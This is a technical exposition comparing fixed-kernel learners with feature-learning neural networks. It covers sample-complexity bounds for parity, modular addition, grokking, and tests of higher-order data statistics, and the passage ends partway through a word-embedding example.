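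The number of examples a fixed kernel needs depends on the target. For inputs with 784 coordinates and no preferred directions, there are about 80 million linearly independent cubic functions, and the kernel needs a comparable number of examples to learn a typical one. For some targets, such as the parity of $d$ bits, the required number grows exponentially with $d$.

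## Targets a fixed kernel cannot learn from a feasible amount of data

A fixed kernel needs an enormous number of examples to learn the parity of a few hidden bits. Each input is a list of $d$ random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The learner has to find out which $k$. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) compares the task to a light bulb with many switches, a few of which each toggle the bulb regardless of how the others are set.

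When $d=30$ and $k=6$, any five of the six relevant bits give no information about the label, because the sixth is equally likely to flip it or leave it unchanged. The lowest-order nonzero joint cumulant of the label and the inputs therefore has order seven, involving the label and all six bits.

In principle, 30 examples are enough to identify the six relevant bits out of 30. There are 593,775 ways to choose six bits, and a wrong choice agrees with each label half the time, so we expect about 0.0006 wrong choices to fit all 30 examples. A computer can easily check every choice, but Gaussian elimination is faster when the labels are noiseless. If we write the bits as 0 and 1, the label is a sum modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination finds the relevant bits from a number of examples proportional to $d$, as *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016) notes.

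### Counting dimensions

Any method that uses a fixed kernel $K(x,x')$ predicts with a function of the form

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\alpha_\mu K(x,x_\mu).$$

The labels affect the coefficients $\alpha_\mu$ but not the $P$ functions $K(x,x_\mu)$. Every possible prediction therefore lies in the span $W$ of these functions, which has dimension at most $P$ and does not depend on which bits were chosen.

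For a set $S$ of bits, $\chi_S(x)$ denotes their product. For two different sets $S$ and $T$, $\chi_S\chi_T$ is the product of the bits in exactly one of them, so its average is zero. The candidate targets are therefore orthogonal, and each has mean square 1.

Now choose orthogonal functions $u_1,\dots,u_r$ with mean square 1 that span $W$, where $r\le P$. The best approximation to $\chi_S$ in $W$ captures a fraction $\sum_j\mathbb{E}[u_j\chi_S]^2$ of its variance. For any single $u_j$,

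$$\sum_S\mathbb{E}[u_j\chi_S]^2\le\mathbb{E}[u_j^2]=1,$$

because the squared components of a function along orthogonal directions cannot add up to more than its own mean square. Summing over $j$, we find that the captured fractions of all the candidates add up to at most $P$. On average, the kernel captures at most

$$\frac{P}{\binom dk}$$

of the target's variance. With 10,000 examples this is $10{,}000/593{,}775$, or 1.7%. To bring the average squared error down to 0.1, the kernel needs at least 534,000 examples.

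Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, proves a more general version for targets that are only nearly orthogonal, and traces the argument back to Barron (1993). The proof resembles the conservation law for kernel regression, but it holds for any coefficients, even ones chosen with full knowledge of the target, so changing the ridge, the loss function or the stopping time cannot help. Choosing the training inputs cleverly doesn't help either, as long as the learner commits to them before seeing any labels. Hsu points out that some other algorithms can learn any parity efficiently when they can choose inputs this way, even from noisy labels.

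The bound is an average over the possible sets, so a kernel that favours one set can do better than the bound on that set. For instance, the kernel $\chi_S(x)\chi_S(x')$ learns the parity $\chi_S$ from a single example. But the kernels of fully connected networks treat all coordinates alike, so their expected performance is the same for every set of a given size.

Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of candidate sets. If the six bits must be neighbours, only 25 sets are possible, and the bound imposes no constraint once $P$ reaches 25. This is consistent with Favero's result that convolutional kernels perform well on local targets.

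The bound also concerns squared error, whereas a classifier needs only the correct sign, which even a tiny prediction can have. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) explain in *Approximate is Good Enough* that proving comparably strong bounds on classification error for any explicit class of targets would have major consequences in complexity theory, so such proofs are probably difficult.

If $k$ grows in proportion to $d$, the required number of examples grows exponentially. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) contrast this with mean-field scaling. They prove that, under this scaling, polynomially many examples are enough for a Bayesian network of fixed depth to learn any function a polynomial-size network can compute.

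### Can a finite-width correction rescue the kernel?

The theorem allows the kernel to be random, so it applies to the tangent kernel of a finite network at its random initialization. It also applies to the part of the $1/N$ correction that redefines the kernel without using the labels, but not to the part that is cubic in the labels.

If the total correction to a fixed-kernel model's predictions is small, the network will still predict these targets poorly. Suppose the network's predictions differ from the kernel model's by 0.1 in root mean square. With labels of size 1 and 10,000 examples, the kernel model's root-mean-square error averages at least 0.98, so the network's averages at least 0.88. To reach a squared error of 0.1, the correction would have to be at least 0.67. This argument is a proof, and it holds whatever the source of the correction.

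A large correction, however, can take the prediction out of $W$ through terms that are cubic in the labels. These terms could be very useful for parity. Multiplying three training inputs bit by bit gives a new input whose correct label is the product of their three labels, so 400 examples yield 10.6 million new ones. A learner that estimates the coefficient of each six-bit parity by averaging over all of these new examples has an expected squared error of $593{,}774/10{,}586{,}800$, or 5.6%, and its prediction is purely cubic in the original labels.

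An ordinary network is unlikely to do this. The rule requires the sum $\sum_i x_i\,x_{\mu i}\,x_{\nu i}\,x_{\rho i}$ over the coordinates of four inputs. The fourth cumulant of a fully connected network depends only on the inputs' pairwise dot products, which do not determine this sum. The first correction therefore plausibly does not solve parity even where it is large, but this has not been proved. The expansion is also unreliable where the correction is large, so a failure of its first term would not imply that the network fails.

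### What parity costs a trained network

Networks trained by gradient descent also need many steps to learn parity. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on fresh examples, with up to 30 bits and $k$ up to 4. For every kind of network, at least a fifth of the runs learned the task at some learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as $d$ to a power proportional to $k$. The error hardly moved for most of training, then fell quickly.

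They explain how gradient descent finds the relevant bits. A ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1 is active when most of the bits are $+1$. The first gradient step changes weight $i$ in proportion to the average of $y\,x_i$, where inputs that leave the neuron inactive count as zero. If bit $i$ is relevant, $y\,x_i$ is the product of the other $k-1$ relevant bits; otherwise, it is a product of $k+1$ bits. The neuron's on-off pattern correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the weights on the relevant bits change more.

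With 31 bits and $k=6$, the two averages have sizes 0.00028 and 0.00006. Even with ten million examples, each has a sampling error of 0.00022, so the averages do not reliably identify the relevant bits. A kernel that gives equal weight to every six-bit parity would need fewer than a million examples. This calculation covers only one neuron and one step, but at these sizes there is no reason to assume that the network needs less data than the kernel.

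| Method | Examples needed for a parity of $k$ bits out of $d$ |
|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, small squared error | About $d^k/k!$ |
| Two-layer network, best proved results for gradient methods | About $d^{k-1}$, up to logarithmic factors |
| Gaussian elimination, noiseless labels | About $d$ |
| Trying every set, noiseless labels | About $k\log_2 d$ |

The network's entry comes from results reviewed in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024). For $k=2$ and $d=1{,}000$, the kernel needs hundreds of thousands of examples, while the network needs a number proportional to $d$, up to logarithmic factors. For larger $k$ the network gains a factor of about $d$, but when $d$ is small, the $k!$ factor that favours the kernel can cancel this gain. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) mentions a conjecture that the best sample count is about $d^{k/2}$, and notes that larger models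 can often learn from fewer examples.

Barak and colleagues' narrow networks allow a more direct comparison. A network with 30 inputs and 10 hidden ReLU neurons has about 320 parameters, so its initial tangent kernel can only fit functions in a space of at most about 320 dimensions. There are 27,405 four-bit parities of 30 inputs, so even with unlimited data the kernel can capture at most 1.2% of a parity's variance, on average across all of them. Networks of this size nevertheless learned to classify four-bit parities with 100% accuracy, so they must have changed their features. More recently, *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) derived a lower bound on how many functionally distinct neurons a network must start with to learn sparse parities.

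### A different use of "correlational"

In the statistical query model, the learner has no access to individual examples. It queries the average of some function of the input and label, and receives an answer that may be wrong by up to a tolerance $\tau$. In a correlational statistical query, it queries $\mathbb{E}[y\,h(x)]$, the correlation between the label $y$ and a function $h$ of its choice. Much of the theory of parity learning uses "correlational" in this sense, which has little to do with Gaussian models.

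The learner can use any function $h$, however complicated. If $h$ is the product of the right six bits, the answer is 1 and identifies the target, but the learner doesn't know in advance which $h$ to choose. If $h$ has mean square 1, the inequality from the kernel proof implies that at most $1/\tau^2$ candidate parities have a correlation with it larger than $\tau$. For all the others, 0 is an acceptable answer, so the query does not distinguish between them. With a tolerance of $\tau = 0.01$, a learner needs at least about 59 queries to find six bits out of 30, and about 1.7 billion to find ten out of 100.

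Gradient descent on the squared loss makes queries of this kind. The derivative of $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ with respect to a weight $w$ is $f\,\partial f/\partial w-y\,\partial f/\partial w$, and only the second term contains the label. Up to sign, its average is the correlation of the label with the function $\partial f/\partial w$. These functions stay the same throughout training in the Gaussian limit, but in a network that learns features they change after every step, so later queries can depend on earlier answers. An algorithm that is correlational in this sense therefore need not have a fixed kernel or be limited to second-order statistics.

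The number of nearly orthogonal targets, called their statistical-query dimension, limits both kinds of learner. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) proves that when this number grows faster than any polynomial, kernels of polynomial size cannot even weakly approximate all the targets.

These query bounds do not apply directly to ordinary training because they assume that the answers may have worst-case errors. The errors in a real batch of examples come from random sampling, and the batch may contain exact information about the target. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the bounds apply most cleanly to gradient descent on the true average loss with added Gaussian noise. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) cites a counterexample in which a contrived architecture and starting point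 make stochastic gradient descent carry out Gaussian elimination.

### One hidden direction

The advantage of learned features is much clearer for single-index models, where the target $y=g(\beta\cdot x)$ depends only on the input's projection onto an unknown direction $\beta$. A rotation-invariant kernel has no bias towards $\beta$, so it still needs about $d^m$ examples if $g$ is a polynomial of degree $m$. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) compares this with earlier results in which two-layer networks learn some high-degree polynomials from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

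Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere in 100 dimensions and the target is a linear function of $\beta\cdot x$ plus an equally large cubic part. There are 171,600 independent cubic functions on this sphere after removing their linear parts. By the same dimension argument, a fixed kernel trained on 10,000 examples captures at most 5.8% of the cubic part, averaged over all directions $\beta$.

However, we can estimate the direction $\beta$ from the linear part. If we multiply each of the 10,000 inputs by its label and average the results, we get a vector whose cosine with $\beta$ is about 0.99. We then only need to fit a function of one variable. A network that changes its hidden weights can both find the direction and fit the function. The kernel may learn the linear part just as well, but it cannot use that to make the cubic part easier to learn.

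The network also starts slowly if the target has no linear part. A random direction in 100 dimensions has a typical cosine of 0.1 with $\beta$. For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials of degree $m$ in two directions with cosine $q$ have correlation $q^m$, so the gradient that pulls a neuron towards $\beta$ is proportional to $m\,q^{m-1}$. At $q=0.1$ this factor is 1 for a linear target, 0.2 for a quadratic one and 0.03 for a cubic one. As the neuron turns towards $\beta$, $q$ grows and so does the pull. The time plain gradient descent takes therefore depends more on the lowest degree in the target (its information exponent) than on the highest.

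Changing the algorithm can reduce the number of examples needed. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) analyses a gradient-based method that needs about $d^{s^*/2}$ examples, where the exponent $s^*$ depends on $g$. If $\beta$ is not too sparse and $s^*$ is at least 2, this number matches a statistical-query lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

### Staircases

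Parity is hard for gradient methods because no part of the answer is useful until all of it is known. We can remove this obstacle by adding simpler terms:

$$y=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6 .$$

Abbe and others have studied how networks learn such staircase functions, in which each term adds one new bit to the term before it. (The relevant bits can be any six of the 30, in any order.)

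A step-by-step search starts by correlating the label with each single bit, and only $x_1$ gives a nonzero average. It then correlates the label with $x_1x_i$ for each remaining $i$, which reveals $x_2$, and so on. The search takes 165 correlations instead of 593,775. Each correct correlation equals 1, and with 1,000 examples the sampling error is about 0.08, so the search will almost certainly succeed.

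Gradient descent can follow the same path. Once a neuron has a large weight on $x_1$, whether it is active depends on $x_1$, so the gradient for its weight on $x_2$ depends on the correlation between $y$ and $x_1x_2$. If the target is only the six-bit parity, that correlation is zero.

A fixed kernel gains much less from the simpler terms. We can apply the dimension bound separately to the terms of each degree, averaging over the choice and order of the relevant bits. With 10,000 examples, the kernel misses at least 98% of the six-bit term, 93% of the five-bit term and 64% of the four-bit term. Even if it learns the other three terms perfectly, at least 42% of the target's variance remains unexplained.

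### Modular addition

Interactions between only three variables can also be hard for a fixed kernel to learn. In modular addition, the inputs $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, and the answer $c$ is the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. If we know only one of the inputs, every answer is equally likely, so neither input alone helps predict $c$. A network usually receives each number as a list of $p$ coordinates, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Any two different numbers are equally far apart in this encoding, so it contains no information about their order, such as that 4 comes after 3.

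*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed kernel needs a constant fraction of the $p^2$ sums as training data to learn addition modulo $p$. Below that fraction, its expected squared error is at least half that of always predicting zero. The theorem covers kernels that learn equally well when the numbers are renamed. Such a kernel learns the true addition table no better than a version with its rows, columns and answers shuffled, and with too few sums it cannot learn all the shuffled versions.

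The dimension argument gives a rough value for the constant. We can treat the table as a function of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that equals $p$ where $c$ is the correct answer and 0 elsewhere, and subtract its mean of 1. If we fix any two of the three numbers, the resulting function averages to zero over the third. Functions with this property form a space of dimension $(p-1)^3$, and the shuffled tables are spread evenly over it. Each training sum supplies $p$ values of the function, one for each possible answer. A kernel trained on $P$ sums therefore captures at most a fraction $Pp/(p-1)^3$ of the variance. For $p=113$ and training on 30% of the table, this limit is 31%.

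This bound is also on squared error, so the largest of the $p$ outputs could still be the correct one. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a lower bound on classification error as an open problem.

For networks, they prove that about $p^{5/3}$ sums are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the network fits the training data with a nearly maximal margin relative to its largest weight. The sufficient fraction of the table shrinks slowly, as $p^{-1/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is still 21% at $p=113$. A small transformer also needed a substantial part of the table at this $p$. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that training on 10% or 20% of the table did not lead to generalisation even after 40,000 passes through the data, whereas training on 30% did.

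Trained networks solve the task with Fourier features. They represent a number $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $2\pi ma/p$ for one or more whole numbers $m$, which places the numbers around a circle. Standard trigonometric identities turn products of these features into the cosine and sine of the angle for $a+b$. The correct answer then stands out because

$$\sum_{m=0}^{p-1}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi m(a+b-c)}{p}\Big)$$

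equals $p$ if $c$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Neurons that square their input can compute the products, since $4uv=(u+v)^2-(u-v)^2$. In the new representation, 3 is closer to 4 than to 50 when $m=1$. The original encoding contained no such relation, so the network must have learned it from the labels.

### Delayed generalisation

Networks trained on modular addition often fit their training examples long before they do well on new ones. Researchers call this grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, it happened when networks were trained on 30% to 50% of the addition table, but those trained on 60% or more generalised immediately.

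Kumar and colleagues propose that the network first behaves like a fixed-kernel model, which fits the training data but generalises poorly, and only later changes its features. They studied a two-layer network that learns $y=\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$. The network's initial tangent kernel strongly favours linear functions, so the network first fits the quadratic labels partly with linear functions, and the test error rises. The hidden weights then turn towards $\beta$, and the test error falls.

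Their account requires the initial kernel to be poorly suited to the task and training to start in the lazy regime. The dataset must also be large enough for learned features to succeed, but not so large that training and test errors fall together. They tested the role of laziness by changing the scale of the network's output. A large scale lengthened the delay and a small one removed it. A small scale also removed the delay in a network trained on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. These interventions are stronger evidence than observing that the kernel changes late in training.

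Mohamadi and colleagues also measured the tangent kernel, which changed very little before the network fitted its training data and by orders of magnitude more afterwards. Starting with smaller weights removed the delay but made training harder.

Earlier explanations attributed the delay to the weights gradually shrinking. Kumar and colleagues found a counterexample in modular addition with $p=23$, where the weights grew during training with no penalty on their size. The network trained on 90% of the table. The kernel bound above excludes nothing at that fraction, so it cannot explain this delay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) has since formally analyzed a fast lazy phase followed by a slow phase of feature learning. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

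### Kernel machines that learn their inputs' weighting

A kernel method can solve modular addition if it updates its kernel using the labels. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm that alternates between fitting the training data by ordinary kernel regression and measuring how strongly the fitted function responds to changes in each direction of the input. The next kernel gives more weight to the directions that produced the strongest response.

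With $p=61$, test accuracy stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds, then rose rapidly to 100%. Training error was zero in every round, so it could not be used to predict the change. The matrix of learned weights, however, improved steadily from the start. In the final matrix, the entries in the block linking $a$ to $b$ depended only on the difference or sum of the two numbers modulo $p$. Neural networks trained on the same task developed the same pattern. Delayed generalisation can therefore occur without a neural network or gradient descent.

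Mallinar and colleagues then transformed the inputs with a random matrix of this form before giving them to an ordinary Gaussian kernel. This kernel stayed fixed, yet it generalised better than the one that had to learn the pattern. The result is consistent with Mohamadi and colleagues' theorem, because the transformation builds in the cyclic order of the numbers, so the kernel no longer treats them all alike.

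## Testing a dataset for structure beyond pairwise correlation

Parity and modular addition are artificial tasks whose low-order statistics reveal little or nothing about the answer. To see how much a network relies on higher-order statistics in a real dataset, we can remove them and measure how much worse the network performs. A standard way to remove them is to make a Gaussian copy, a synthetic dataset that keeps only the mean and covariance of each class.

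### Building and reading a Gaussian copy

One test compares a network trained on the original training set with one trained on a Gaussian copy, in which each class's inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of that class's training inputs. Both networks start from the same random initialization and are tested on original examples. The gap between their accuracies estimates how much the higher-order statistics contribute. The copy is Gaussian because, of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy and so adds the least extra structure.

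In a parity task, the label is the product of several random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$. With two bits, the bits are equal in one class and have opposite signs in the other, so their covariance is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class. The copy preserves this difference, so a network can learn the task from it. With three or more bits, each bit has mean zero and variance 1 in both classes, and no two bits are correlated in either. The copies of the two classes therefore follow the same distribution, and a network trained on them can do no better than chance.

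The test does not count the label as a variable. By the previous section's count, a difference in covariance between classes is a third-order statistic, because it involves the label and two inputs. A zero gap therefore does not mean that the task is linear. To check whether it is, we can make a second copy in which all classes share one average covariance matrix, so that the best classifier for the copy is linear.

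A task with zero gap can still be hard for a fixed kernel. Two-bit parity has no gap, but a fixed kernel needs far more examples than a trained network to learn it.

### Means first, then covariances

The size of the gap depends on how long the network has trained. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that networks first learn an essentially linear classifier, then learn more complex functions as training continues. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjectured that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step, first exploits the low-order statistics of the inputs and only later the higher-order ones.

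We can follow this in a single neuron. Suppose that two equally common classes have the same covariance matrix $C$ and that their means differ by $m$. While the weights are small, gradient descent moves them in the direction of $m$. As they grow, terms that contain the covariance become important, and the weights turn towards $C^{-1}m$, the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant. The discriminant gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each class. If $m=(1,1)$ and the coordinates are independent Gaussians with variances 4 and 0.25, projecting onto $m$ classifies 69% of examples correctly, and projecting onto $C^{-1}m$ raises this to 85%.

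The fourth cumulant within each class enters only through terms cubic in the weights, so it affects training last. Refinetti and colleagues trained a neuron on two classes shaped like rectangles. It reached zero test error on the original data, but on the Gaussian copy it got no further than the linear discriminant. Its decision boundary was a straight line throughout training, so the neuron used more of the data's statistics without learning a more complex kind of function. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) adopts the conjecture and describes similar stages in a perceptron, which is also a single neuron.

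This calculation does not readily extend even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues tested larger networks by experiment. They trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of it, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images:

| Training images | Steps during which accuracy matched normal training |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copy | About 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks, one per class | About 1,000 |
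| CIFAR-5m, more realistic generated images | About 2,000 |

The same order appeared in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, so the order does not depend on starting from independent random weights.

The gap is large by the end of training. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) cites a loss of up to 65 percentage points in test accuracy when Refinetti and colleagues removed the higher-order cumulants of each class from the CIFAR-10 training set. The type of network matters too. After long training, the two-layer network did better on real images when trained on the Gaussian copy than when trained on images from the ten generative networks. For this simple network, accurate means and covariances were apparently more useful than approximate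 higher-order structure.

### Editing the statistics of real images

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on synthetic ones at many points during training. Accuracy peaked first on images with independently drawn pixels, then later and higher on Gaussian images with the correct class means and covariances. Both accuracies then fell, often below chance. The fall was small on MNIST, where images drawn from the means and covariances alone, with pixel values kept in the valid range, still look like digits. Images generated the same way for CIFAR-10 look nothing like their classes.

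A network may do badly on synthetic images only because they look unlike its training images. Belrose and colleagues therefore also edited real images. They changed the images of one class as little as possible while giving the class the mean and covariance of another. In one dimension, this edit shifts and stretches the values. A milder edit matches only the distribution of each pixel. For example, a photograph of a Pekinese edited to match the pixel distributions of goldfish images still shows a dog, but with reddish fur.

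Early in training, networks often assigned the edited images to the class that had supplied the statistics. One convolutional network did so for more than 40% of images after about 1,000 of its 65,536 training steps. Chance is 10%, and a network that didn't use these statistics would have scored lower, because it would have kept assigning the images to their original class. These edits are stronger evidence than matching accuracy curves, because changing the low-order statistics changed the networks' classifications.

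The same idea works for text. If we encode each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, the average product of $k$ coordinates is the probability that $k$ particular tokens appear at $k$ particular positions. The second-order statistics of text are therefore the frequencies of pairs of tokens. Belrose and colleagues generated text from the frequencies of single tokens and of neighbouring pairs, and tested Pythia language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on it. The loss fell to a minimum after 64 to 256 training steps, then rose until about step 1,000. It then fell again as the models learned to infer the pattern from earlier tokens in the same sequence, although in the smaller models it later rose again.

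The rise does not prove that the models had learned third-order statistics. Pairs of tokens two or ten places apart are also second-order statistics, and Belrose and colleagues left them out because including them would have needed much more memory. A model that had learned these longer-range pairs would also do worse on text that lacks them.

### Errors in the copy

An inaccurate copy can produce a gap unrelated to higher-order statistics. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, each with 1,024 pixels in every colour channel. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 images has rank at most 499, so the copy does not vary in more than half of all directions. Even if two classes had the same true covariance, their copies would occupy different subspaces, and a network could learn to tell them apart by that alone.

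On CIFAR-100, Refinetti and colleagues found that accuracy after training on the Gaussian copy diverged very early for the deeper networks. These networks may use higher-order statistics almost from the start, or the covariance estimates may just be poor. The estimates are better but still rough on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimated variances along the principal directions of a colour channel would range from about 0.3 to 2.1.

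We can measure this error by drawing a Gaussian copy with as many examples per class as the original dataset, fitting new Gaussians to that copy, and repeating the test. The first copy has no higher-order statistics within its classes, so any gap must come from estimation error.

**Clipping.** Pixel values lie between 0 and 255, but Gaussian values can fall outside this range, so Refinetti and colleagues set negative values to 0 and values above 255 to 255. This can change the means and covariances that the Gaussian copy should preserve. For a mostly dark pixel with mean 30 and standard deviation 60, clipping raises the mean to 42 and lowers the standard deviation to 45. Belrose and colleagues instead searched numerically for high-entropy images that stay within the range and have the correct means and covariances. Accuracy on these images peaked later in training than accuracy on unrestricted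 Gaussian images, so the range restriction alone affects the result.

Refinetti and colleagues fitted separate Gaussians to the red, green and blue channels. If they also drew the channels independently, the Gaussian copy lost the covariances between colours, so part of the gap between the copy and the real data is due to second-order structure.

Refinetti and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and trained a small convolutional network on Gaussian copies of the data. A copy with ten Gaussians, one for each original class, eventually gave better accuracy than a copy with two, one for each merged class. Some of the higher-order structure in a merged class is only a difference in means or covariances between the original classes within it. The size of the gap between the real data and a Gaussian copy therefore depends on how finely we divide the data.

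The test also misses any structure that the network fails to learn. An ordinary network trained to predict the parity of ten hidden bits out of 100 would probably do no better than chance on either the original or the copy, so there would be no gap between them.

### Classes that differ only in a fourth cumulant

Real images mix useful higher-order statistics with useful means and covariances. Székely and colleagues separated them by constructing two classes with the same mean and covariance. In one class, the $d$ coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. The other class is identical except along one hidden direction $u$ of length 1, where

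$$u\cdot x=\frac{\sqrt\beta\,g+z}{\sqrt{1+\beta}} .$$

Here $g$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $z$ is a standard Gaussian. With $\beta=10$, as in the paper, the inputs form two clumps along $u$, centred at $\pm0.95$ with standard deviation 0.30. The mean is still 0 and the variance 1, but the fourth cumulant is $-1.65$. A Gaussian copy of this class would be indistinguishable from the other class.

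For comparison, Székely and colleagues used a second task in which the two classes have different variances along $u$. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with $5d$ hidden neurons, and fitted the same number of random features by regularised linear regression. The number of examples needed per class scales as follows:

| Difference between the classes | Trained network | Random features |
|---|---|---|
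| Variance along $u$ | About $d$ | About $d^2$ |
| Fourth cumulant along $u$ | About $d^2$ | Still at chance with about $d^2$ |

With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to $d$ would be enough for the second task. Székely and colleagues argue that polynomial-time algorithms need about $d^2$ examples, assuming an unproved conjecture about which problems such algorithms can solve. If the conjecture holds, the trained networks use examples about as efficiently as any practical method can.

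A fixed-kernel model would struggle even at infinite width, so having only $5d$ random features may not be the only reason they failed. The simplest function that separates the classes has degree four in $u\cdot x$. There are about 4.4 million independent functions of degree four in 100 dimensions, so by the previous section's dimension argument, a rotation-invariant kernel trained on 20,000 examples would on average miss more than 90% of the required function.

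Another experiment used the same network but varied the scale of its output, which controls how lazy training is. The task was to distinguish one-dimensional "images" of 20 pixels with sharp edges from Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. The lazier the training, the more examples the network needed, and the laziest network did not learn the task even with 20,000 examples. Since only the output scale differed, this result links the need for more examples directly to the lack of feature learning.

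### Filters that form only on non-Gaussian inputs

Higher-order statistics can change what a network learns internally even when they hardly affect its accuracy. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons on artificial 28-by-28-pixel images. In one class, brightness varied over shorter distances than in the other. The images had sharp edges, which make their statistics non-Gaussian. The network classified more than 98% of them correctly, and about half of its neurons developed localised filters, with large weights only in a small region of the image.

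They then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same class covariances. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but none of the neurons developed localised filters. Their weights instead formed wave-like patterns across the whole image. Higher-order statistics therefore had little effect on accuracy here but determined the form of the filters, which is what an interpretability researcher would want to explain.

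Ingrosso and Goldt measured localisation with the inverse participation ratio, $\sum_i w_i^4/(\sum_i w_i^2)^2$. It is about 0.001 when the weights on all 784 pixels are equal in size, and 0.1 when ten pixels have equal weights and the rest are zero. In a smaller network, a theory that replaces the inputs with a suitable Gaussian model predicted the test error accurately at first, but failed at about the time this ratio began to rise.

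However, non-Gaussian inputs are not sufficient for filters to become localised. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) showed that filters do not become localised when trained on inputs from elliptical distributions. We can construct such a distribution by multiplying a Gaussian vector $z$ by a random positive number $r$, so that $x=rz$. If $r$ varies, the coordinates of $x$ are non-Gaussian and dependent, even if those of $z$ are uncorrelated.

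We can see why from the gradient for a single ReLU neuron. With labels 0 and 1 and squared loss, the average gradient has two parts. Since $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely, the first part is half the covariance matrix times the weights. The second is the average of $x$ over inputs from class 1 that activate the neuron. Multiplying by $r$ does not change which inputs activate it, so this average is the Gaussian value times the mean of $r$. The neuron therefore follows the same equation as on Gaussian data except for one constant.

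For the inputs that Lufkin and colleagues analysed, localisation depends on the distribution of individual pixels and is strongest when every pixel is either $+1$ or $-1$. So to predict whether a nonzero fourth cumulant in a dataset will change the features a network learns, we also need to know how the cumulant enters the gradient.

### Climbing a hierarchy one pair at a time

Some complicated functions become accessible through simple correlations if the learner can build on what it has already found. Suppose that an input consists of two words, each with two letters, and that the nine possible words form three groups of synonyms:

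| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| A | pp, qr, rq |
| B | pq, qp, rr |
| C | pr, rp, qq |

All 81 inputs are equally likely. If the first word is in A, the label is $+1$. If it is in B, the label is $+1$ unless the second word is in C. If it is in C, the label is $+1$ only if the second word is also in C. In all other cases, the label is $-1$.

No single letter is correlated with the label, because every letter is equally common in each group. But if we average the label over all inputs with a given first word, we get 1 for words in A, $1/3$ for those in B and $-1/3$ for those in C, so we can identify synonyms by their shared average. The average is $1/3$ for every second word, so the second word alone is uninformative.

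A Gaussian copy that represents each letter by its own coordinate keeps only the class means and the pairwise relations between letters. Only the two letters of the first word have different pairwise relations in the two classes, so a classifier based on these statistics gets at most 7 out of 9 inputs right, compared with 6 out of 9 for always answering $+1$. Once we have found the groups, however, we can recover the complete rule by replacing both words with their group names and averaging the label over the nine pairs of groups.

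A network can follow the same steps if its first layer processes pairs of letters. Words with the same correlation with the label receive the same average update early in training, so synonyms acquire similar representations. A convolutional network applies the same filters at both positions, so it can use the groups it learned from the first word to process the second.

The random hierarchy model of Cagnetta and others extends this idea to many levels, using randomly chosen rules to expand each symbol into symbols at the level below. With $L$ levels, our example would have $d=2^L$ letters. Each extra level weakens the correlation between the lowest-level words and the label. If each one halves this correlation, the number of examples needed to detect it above sampling noise quadruples per level, reaching about $4^L=d^2$, far fewer than the $3^d$ possible inputs. Learning still depends on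 some correlation at the lowest level. If the label averages had been equal for all words, the first step would have revealed nothing, as with parity.

Favero studied such hierarchies with diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. He found that the number of examples needed to learn them grows only polynomially with the dimension of the data. His theory also predicts an abrupt transition during generation, which he observed in image and language models. That observation supports the idea that natural data have a similar hierarchical structure, but it does not show that networks learn natural data by combining pairs at successive levels of the hierarchy.

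### Pairwise data in a network that learns features

Pairwise statistics alone can produce rich representations. Word embeddings represent each word by a list of numbers, or vector, and we can derive them from a table of how much more often than chance two words occur near each other. Suppose that the table for four words is:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
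| queen | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
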